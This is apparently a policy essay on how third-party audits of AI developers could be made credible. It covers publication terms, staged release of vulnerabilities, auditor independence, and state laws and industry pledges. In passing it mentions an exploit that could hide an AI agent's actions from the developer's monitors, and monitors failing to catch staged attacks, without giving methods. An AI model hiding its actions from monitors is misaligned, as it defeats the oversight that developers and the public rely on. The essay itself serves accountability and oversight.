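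In each of its two reports, Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. One report will cover the incentives in training, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the terms and limits of its work, and that Apollo considers this essential. The older contracts made their own terms confidential, so a tester who found the conditions too restrictive might not have been free to explain why.

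A statement of what nobody checked can be among the most useful in a report. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found in its production safeguards. The two organisations reported this claim but added that they hadn't verified the fixes.

Apollo's need to confirm what employees say is more awkward. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week in April, and Apollo can't find the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to formally attest that the remark is true, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

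A company has good reasons not to let lunchtime remarks stand as its official position. But OpenAI also has a motive to refuse to confirm any embarrassing statement, even a true one, and readers can't tell whether an unconfirmed statement was false or just embarrassing. Apollo could help by publishing how many statements it submitted, how many OpenAI confirmed and what subjects the rest concerned. Readers would have little to worry about if OpenAI confirmed 19 of 20 statements, but should be suspicious if it confirmed only 4.

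Apollo's terms come close to a pre-committed release. Apollo announced both reports before it had any findings, so people would notice if they didn't appear. But its summary gives no publication dates and doesn't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. In that case, the contract should let the auditor publish what she has, including the fact that the developer stopped the work.

### Findings that would help an attacker

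A promise to publish everything immediately can require auditors to release findings that are dangerous to publish. METR and Redwood discovered an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an AI agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. Under such a promise, they would have had to publish the method before OpenAI had fixed the fault, which would have been irresponsible.

People who look for flaws in ordinary software solved most of this problem long ago. They tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. An audit contract could release its findings in similar stages:

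- On the fixed date, the auditor publishes her conclusion on each claim, the limits of her access and a list of the redactions.
- Ninety days later she publishes the vulnerabilities, except where an agreed outsider decides that the details would still help an attacker.
- After two years she publishes everything else apart from trade secrets and the details that remain dangerous.

Publication of the conclusion should never be delayed. A statement such as "The monitoring failed to detect three of the ten methods we tried" gives an attacker very little, because it doesn't describe the methods. Fixing a flaw in a developer's monitoring may take longer than fixing an ordinary bug if it requires a new model. That is a reason for the outsider to extend the second stage, setting a new date each time, but it doesn't justify letting the developer extend it alone.

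Engineers may also tell an auditor less if they expect their explanations to appear in a public report, whatever its release date. METR thinks it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on. The promise to publish should therefore cover the auditor's findings, but not every document and conversation behind them.

### Would developers still agree to an audit?

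A developer that can hide bad results has little to lose from an audit. In the earlier example of 100 developers, suppose 70 per cent are safe, audits are always right, and readers value a safe developer at 100 and an unsafe one at 0. With selective release, 65 developers are silent: 50 that had no audit and 15 that failed one. Readers therefore value a silent developer at 54 on average (50 × 70 ÷ 65). A developer that has an audit is valued at 100 if it passes and 54 if it fails, an average of 86.

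With a promised release, a failed audit is worth 0 and the average value falls to 70. Readers would assume the same value for a developer that had no audit, so the developer would gain nothing by paying for one. The most serious objection to promised release is that a rule meant to get more unfavorable reports published could leave the public with no reports at all.

The objection weakens if developers know something about how safe they are. A developer that is 90 per cent sure it is safe expects 90 from a promised audit and 70 without it, so it has good reason to sign. As confident developers sign, the ones that haven't signed begin to look worse, and unravelling starts again, this time at the decision to sign. This happens only if the public knows which developers had the chance to sign, and if a good result is worth something to customers, investors or regulators.

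The little evidence there is suggests that developers will accept more than the objection implies. OpenAI agreed to Apollo's terms although nobody forced it to, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's assessment in early 2026 without any right to approve the public report as a whole. But the four companies could still redact their private information or leave silently. OpenAI also accepted Apollo's terms under unusual public pressure after this year's incidents, and it might not sign again without that pressure. Developers can also protect themselves by accepting promised release but narrowing what the auditor may look at. OpenAI's terms give Apollo good publication rights but cover a limited set of claims, models and periods. An evaluator who negotiates hard over the report may get less access as a result.

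If a developer will accept only a private audit, the audit can still be worth doing, since the developer may fix what the auditor finds. But the developer shouldn't be able to advertise the result. The contract could require the developer to choose at the start between a private audit that it may never cite and a public one that it must publish.

### Would auditors soften what they write?

An auditor who knows the public will read her report may choose gentler words than she would use in a private memo. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after comments from OpenAI. They stand by its findings but acknowledge that they weighed the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident.

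METR made similar choices in its assessment of the four companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Dropping a weak claim is good practice whatever the motive. Leaving out comparisons is a bigger loss, because a reader deciding which developer to trust would want to know which had the worst monitoring.

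Auditors would have to soften their findings severely before the softening did more harm than selective release. If a developer would otherwise have published only half of the serious findings, the public is better off with a promise to release them all, unless the auditor softens more than half of them so much that readers miss the point. Another researcher can also follow up a softened finding, because it is still published.

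The auditor can guard against softening her findings by choosing her words before she has results. She might write in the contract that the report will call the developer's claim false if the monitor catches fewer than 80 of 100 staged attacks. If it catches 71, neither she nor the developer can change "false" to "partly supported" without everyone noticing. This wouldn't work for findings she didn't expect, because she has to choose the words for those afterwards.

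### Where the full report should go

Redaction is less harmful if somebody with power over the developer reads the unredacted report. The developer's board is the obvious candidate because it can stop a release the same day, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company and may also want the findings kept quiet. A regulator has more reason to act for the public, but it needs legal powers, staff who understand the report, and secure computers to store it. Collecting reports without reading them would not protect anyone and would create an attractive target for spies.

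The best arrangement is for the auditor to give the developer and the regulator the full report on the day it is finished, before the developer proposes any redactions. The regulator could then compare it with the public version and say whether the cuts changed its meaning. Where no regulator has that role, a law firm or university could hold a copy and release it on the date in the contract.

The auditor should also publish the cryptographic hash of the full report that day. The hash reveals none of the contents, but it proves that a finished text exists, so the developer can't pretend the work is still going on. When the full report comes out, anyone can calculate its hash and check that nobody has rewritten it since.

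## Do these safeguards work when the developer chooses and pays the auditor?

None of the five safeguards stops an auditor from softening her report so that the developer will hire her again. Suppose her firm makes $2 million a year in profit from the developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the work for the next five years from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. The harsh report would then cost the firm an expected $4 million (0.4 × 5 × $2 million), even if the developer couldn't delay or censor it.

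### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the written rules, which were strict. Auditors had access to each plant in three seasons to measure its air and water pollution, and had to send their report to the state regulator by 15 February. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

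But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers put a random half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
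- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

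Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

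Under the old rules, only 7 per cent of the auditors' dust readings were over the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the engineers'. Some of this gap could have arisen without false reporting, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. But that wouldn't explain why nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

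The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

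The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was just above the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to be expensive. An AI developer that faces no consequences for a bad report may likewise not change its behaviour.

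### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced it as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. This suggests that accuracy pay made a difference. Since it began for all those auditors at once, something else may have changed at the same time, but the jump is hard to explain without accuracy pay.

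In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. On average, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

The parts probably depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some backchecks. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the job. So copying only the cheapest part would probably fall far short of an 80 per cent reduction.

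### Copying the reform in a small field

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the second year of the experiment, 34 audit firms. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and few organisations can examine a training run.

Random assignment can work even when few auditors are qualified. If six firms are qualified and one is lenient, a developer with a free choice can hire the lenient one every time, while a random draw selects it one time in six. The organiser would first have to exclude firms with conflicts of interest, which might leave only three, but a draw among three is still better than the developer's choice. Each assignment should probably last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

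A central pool with few payers is easy to set up, but each payer has a lot of power over it. If four developers pay equal shares and one leaves, the pool loses a quarter of its income. The developers could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, or a law could make payment compulsory.

Backchecks suit claims that two people can measure in the same way. A second team could recount a sample of chip-hours or rerun 20 of an auditor's 100 staged attacks. A judgement that training made a model deceptive would be much harder to backcheck, because two honest experts might disagree. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the backchecks came from colleges that never audited the plants in the study. In AI, a firm that checks another's work this year may have its own work checked by that firm next year, which would give both a reason to be lenient. A university or government institute that doesn't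 sell audits would be a better choice.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. If five developers each have two audits a year and a fifth of those audits are backchecked, the auditors can be ranked on only two results a year. It would make more sense to backcheck a few measurements in every audit and hold back part of the fee until the backchecks agree with the auditor's results.

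### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that they were inventing numbers. An auditor of an AI developer is more likely to believe what she writes, but her report can still be biased.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argue that unconscious bias is a bigger problem in financial auditing than deliberate corruption. An accountant who depends on a client gradually comes to see doubtful items the client's way, and she may sincerely think she is impartial. Threatening her with prison for fraud won't help much, because she doesn't think she is committing fraud. The paper relies mainly on earlier psychological research and doesn't measure how often this happens in real audits.

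AI audits involve many judgments that this kind of bias can affect. Suppose an auditor stages 100 attacks on a developer's monitoring software, which misses 20. She has to decide whether each missed attack was realistic enough to count. If she gives the developer the benefit of the doubt and excludes ten of them, the detection rate rises from 80 per cent to 89 per cent (80 ÷ 90). Each exclusion may look reasonable on its own, and she may never notice that she didn't examine the 80 detected attacks as critically.

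Work by Bazerman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial. The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But much of the misreporting there looks like fabrication, so the experiment can't show that the reform would work as well against unconscious bias. The best remedy for that bias is probably to remove the auditor's dependence on the developer.

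### Why disclosing a conflict isn't enough

A cheaper remedy is to leave the conflict in place and disclose it to readers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested estimates. Some advisers earned more if the person's final estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

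Advisers who profited from high estimates inflated their advice, and inflated it further when the experimenters told the estimators about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. The advisers may have felt that the estimators had received fair warning, or may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

The experiment used a game with coins, which is very different from an audit. A professional auditor has a reputation to protect, and other experts may criticise her published report. So the experiment doesn't prove that disclosure makes audits worse, but it is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone. A reader who learns that an auditor has business with the developer still doesn't know whether to discount the report by 5 per cent or ignore it. Disclosure is more useful before the auditor is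 appointed, when someone can still choose a different one.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. American rules for financial auditors go further than disclosure and bar the audit firm, the people who work on the audit and their immediate families from directly owning any of the client's shares.

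AI auditing should probably adopt the same ban, although it would exclude some of the best candidates. Many evaluators used to work for developers and may still own shares they can't easily sell because the company isn't listed. Assigning them to audit a competitor wouldn't solve the problem, since a shareholder in one company may profit from a harsh report on its rival.

### Anthropic and Accenture

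Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

An auditor's other business interests may create a bigger conflict than its fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture helps other companies adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could damage its business. Research on credit ratings suggests that such interests matter. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was larger where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

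The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators appeared on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. According to AFP, its minimum conditions were that developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The company thinks pooled or government money should eventually pay for the work, but that the work is too important and urgent to wait. Until then, it will use different evaluators with different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The deal leaves Accenture free to evaluate other developers,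 according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Those are fair reasons to pay an evaluator now, but they don't explain why the first one had to be a business partner. Anthropic says that Accenture understands how companies use AI. That knowledge is useful, but Anthropic could have hired Accenture as an adviser and given the evaluation to someone else. Accenture also announced a similar deal with OpenAI days before its December deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI deal makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would create the same problem if Accenture evaluated OpenAI.

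Anthropic's publication terms may put further pressure on newcomers. According to The Indian Express, the company told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluator firms while they establish a working relationship. It said evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish. A new firm therefore has to win the trust of the company it is evaluating before it gets full control of its reports, which gives it a strong reason not to be too critical at first.

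### METR and its donors

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, so it relies mainly on donations. It announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* lists several other funders with close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing AI risks.

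Refusing fees doesn't entirely remove the developer's influence, since METR still needs free access to models and large amounts of free computing for its tests. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Working unpaid also doesn't guarantee the auditor control of the text. METR took no payment for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version, according to Tom's Guide.

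An auditor's donors may also have a financial interest in the developer. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund organisations that support METR. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but had not checked it. Forbes estimated that the stake, which Moskovitz had moved into a nonprofit, was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. That could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Even if Bass is right about the money, a donor's investment is a much less direct influence than a fee from the developer, and it doesn't show that anyone at METR changed a finding.

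Donors could also push an evaluator in the opposite direction. A foundation that gives money because it fears an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results than reassuring ones. An evaluator that depends on such donors might exaggerate risks, perhaps without noticing.

The same people and funders also appear at several evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such overlap is not improper and is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it would weaken a system in which evaluators checked each other's work. If METR rechecked Transluce's work, for example, an outsider could reasonably doubt whether the second opinion was fully independent.

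### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Stops the developer from cutting the auditor's pay | Does little if the developer still chooses the auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Stops the developer from choosing a lenient auditor | The regulator may lack expertise or be under political pressure |
| Donor funding | Removes the developer's fee | Donors may have their own interests or stop giving |
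| Fixed terms | Protects the auditor's job for several years | She may soften her last reports to win another term |
| Rotation | Limits how close the auditor gets to the staff | Each new auditor has to learn the systems from the beginning |
| Protection from dismissal and lawsuits | Makes it safer to report bad news | May also protect a careless auditor |

Auditor rotation has a poor record on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same auditor didn't prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one. An auditor known for leniency could also replace the clients it lost. Rotation would work better if someone other than the developer chose the next auditor, and if the two auditors overlapped for a few months so that the new one didn't have to rely on the developer to explain everything.

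A fixed term should be non-renewable, and the auditor should be barred from other work for the developer for a few years afterwards. Otherwise the auditor has a reason to please the developer as the term nears its end. In the earlier example, a single five-year term with guaranteed pay would reduce what the auditor loses on that contract by writing a harsh report from $4 million to nothing. The auditor might still worry that other developers would avoid it, so this works best if most developers use the same system.

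Protection from dismissal can't be absolute, because some auditors will be incompetent or leak secrets. The contract could let an outside panel dismiss the auditor for a stated reason, and let the auditor publish a reply. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal safe harbours to protect auditors who act in good faith. They would limit this protection to auditors who follow established good practice, so that a customer harmed by a negligent audit could still sue.

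Regulators would need legal powers to assign auditors, but developers could copy much of the arrangement voluntarily. Anthropic has said it will add more evaluators. For the next one, it could ask a university to draw up a shortlist of qualified organisations with no business ties to Anthropic and pick one at random. Anthropic could then pay the full cost of a three-year term into an account the university controls. It would still pay for its own audit, but it could no longer choose the auditor or threaten to withhold payment.

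## What do laws, standards and company pledges require?

Nearly all outside checks on AI developers so far have been voluntary, but that is starting to change. Illinois has passed a law that requires an audit, California has passed two laws about auditors, and the largest companies have signed or announced their own commitments. Few of these laws and commitments cover all five safeguards.

### The Illinois audit

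Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation would exceed 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

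Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the companies it covers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about any of this. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to audit its compliance. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements, but mainly checks whether the company follows its own rules, so a weak framework that the company follows faithfully could pass.

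The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the work takes three months, a developer that hires its auditor on 1 January 2028 must publish the report by about the end of April. A developer that waits until 31 December 2028 could, on a literal reading, publish as late as about the end of April 2029. The Act doesn't provide for surprise visits, a minimum number of working days, or an extra audit before a launch or after an incident.

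The Act's rules on where the auditor works favour the developer. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may require her to read material on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes, making copies or removing anything. The Act also requires her to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors are expected to keep working papers, but it doesn't settle which rule takes precedence.

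The auditor has a stronger right to records. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. But the Act doesn't mention a right to interview staff. It protects employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the auditor isn't on that list. An engineer who tells the auditor about such a danger may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the Attorney General.

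The Act requires the developer to publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, whatever it concludes. The developer makes the redactions, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted version, so no regulator is sure to see the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and the Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

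The duty to publish applies only to the audit the Act requires, so a developer could still pay another firm for a private trial audit beforehand and never disclose it.

The penalty for a missing audit or report is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue. If a day's delay to a launch costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine equals the cost of less than two and a half hours of delay. Bad publicity would probably worry a developer more. Developers can also be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so a critical audit could give the Attorney General grounds to sue, though the audit itself carries no penalty.

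### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California's two laws date from 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must be registered. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix the violation or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

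AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give the developer a report that includes any gaps in the evidence and access she had. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or share it with anyone else, and it doesn't require the developer to give the auditor what she asks for.

The other law covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must write the criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a voluntary framework, and under its text no developer has to hire one of these auditors. The auditors must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

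An earlier version would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit is only one piece of relevant evidence. A certificate therefore helps a developer less in court, which weakens the incentive to have an audit but also the incentive to look for the most lenient auditor.

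### Who counts as independent?

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor's report must also list the audit team's conflicts of interest. California's SB 813 would have the state consider similar limits on fees, and whether a verifier depends on the developer for its operations or management.

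AB 1405 is stricter. It rules out any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, a test close to the SEC's. Auditors may not check their own work, and individuals may not audit anything they had material responsibility for as the developer's employee during the past 12 months. Accountants and accounting firms can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

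Accenture, for example, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. It might still count as independent of Anthropic in Illinois, because a shared line of business isn't obviously a financial interest in the other company, but it would have more trouble under AB 1405.

All three laws leave the choice of auditor to the developer, and none requires a cooling-off period after the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

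### New York and the European Union

Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither New York nor California requires independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes Illinois as the only one of the three states that does. But PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough for the law to apply. The two law firms are probably more reliable because they advise clients on these statutes. Even if PYMNTS is right, a single audit would soon be out of date.

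The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the Code into practice, though METR warns that the draft may not fully follow the Code. The hypothetical developer does a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever the model changes materially. It reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a better model is less than a month away.

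For each major risk, this developer gives independent outside evaluators its most capable model versions, including versions with few safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. The developer may skip this step if a model is "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means no riskier than one already evaluated this way. Such access would help an evaluator find out what a model can do, but would be little use for checking whether an executive read the results before approving a release.

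The developer writes its own report on each model before putting it on the market, and the public gets a summary. METR's draft says outside assessment "may inform decisions", which leaves the developer free to ignore it.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms through AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report among the standard's early uses, along with work by Transluce and SecureBio. Although METR used the standard, the release of its report was not fully pre-committed, because the four companies it assessed could still withdraw silently.

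A standard also has limited effect when the developer sets the schedule, as SecureBio found when it had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

The Forum's open letter of 18 September asks for more. Its five minimum conditions are, in substance:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, manage their conflicts of interest and have full control over what they write.
2. Each developer uses several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
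3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions protect only a short list of interests, and the developer has limited time to request them.
4. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and their funding is secure even after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

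The condition on publication goes further than Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which lets the company remove confidential evidence while leaving the conclusion in place. Using several evaluators would also do some of what the backchecks did in Gujarat, because an evaluator that was consistently more lenient than the others would stand out.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people who work for evaluators, such as the chief executive of Transluce. Those who work for evaluators would benefit from guaranteed funding, although that doesn't make it a bad idea. A more serious problem is that the letter doesn't specify when evaluators should arrive, how long they should stay or when their reports are due. A developer could therefore meet all five conditions while inviting evaluators for only three weeks a year, when little is happening.

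### The September pledges

The letter followed public statements by the heads of several AI companies in support of embedded evaluators. It links to posts by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The most important promises here are Altman's "employee-like access", which concerns records, and Amodei's statement that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Both are ambitious, but neither is precise enough to enforce. OpenAI's November agreements fell short of what Altman had promised, and an evaluator that had relied on his promise would have had no obvious way to demand the rest.

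### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed what became known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord commits each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same thing, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

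None of the Accord's four points mentions publication. A company could receive a highly critical audit, show it only to three directors and still fully comply. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, which is useful, but the public wouldn't know whether the company had fixed them.

The auditor's task is also narrow. She assesses whether the developer's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the developer presumably decides what that means. If so, misbehaviour that the software was never designed to catch wouldn't count against the developer.

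Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The audits and reviews may well reassure directors, but it is hard to see why they should reassure people who can't read them.

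### The five questions compared

In the table, "silent" means that the text does not address the question. The EU Code entries follow METR's summary of its example framework, and the Accord entries cover the Accord's four points.

| Instrument | When is the audit? | Where? | What may the auditor see? | When is the report due? | Is release promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Developer may require its own premises | All materials reasonably necessary; silent on interviews | Silent on completion; publication within 30 days of receipt | Yes, a summary and the redacted report |
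| California AB 1405 | Silent | Silent | Silent, but the report must list gaps in access | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 813 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on findings |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code | Developer assesses risk before market release, after material changes and about every six months | Silent | Most capable model versions, with their written reasoning | Developer's own report before market release | Only a summary of the developer's own report |
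| Open letter | Silent | Inside the developer | What senior staff doing similar work can see, plus private interviews | Silent, but time for redactions is limited | Yes, findings and evidence |
| September pledges | No date reported | Inside the developer | "Employee-like access" (Altman) | No date reported | Key findings, "without editorial control" (Amodei) |
| White House Accord | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent; reports go to a board committee |

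Illinois has the only binding promise of release in the table, and the open letter has the best terms on access. The instruments are weakest on timing, since none provides for unannounced visits or guarantees the auditor a minimum number of days.

### Do any of them reach compute claims?

None of these laws, standards or pledges clearly requires an audit of how a developer divides its compute. Most deal with dangerous capabilities, safeguards and internal controls. METR's example framework includes a commitment to allocate appropriate resources to managing risk, but an auditor can't tell from a log of chip-hours whether the resources were appropriate.

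Illinois law comes closest to requiring audits of compute claims, though only indirectly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and the yearly audit covers compliance with that rule. If a company announced that it had used a fifth of its chips last year for work on preventing catastrophes, an auditor could reasonably ask for the logs. The rule would do much less to police a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. A pledge about the next four years may be sincere when made, and the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

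The other route is more promising because an Illinois developer must comply with its own published framework. If the developer promised in that framework to use 180 million H100-hours a year on a listed set of safety projects, the auditor would have to check whether it had, and a shortfall could lead to a fine. No developer has to include such a promise, and one that did could later remove it, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

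### Should the terms be voluntary or binding?

Voluntary terms have taken effect much faster than legal requirements. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within weeks of the September pledges, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois won't begin until 2028. Companies and evaluators can also try different arrangements and drop the ones that fail. Apollo has far better publication terms at OpenAI than those in the company's 2025 contracts, and this improvement didn't require legislation.

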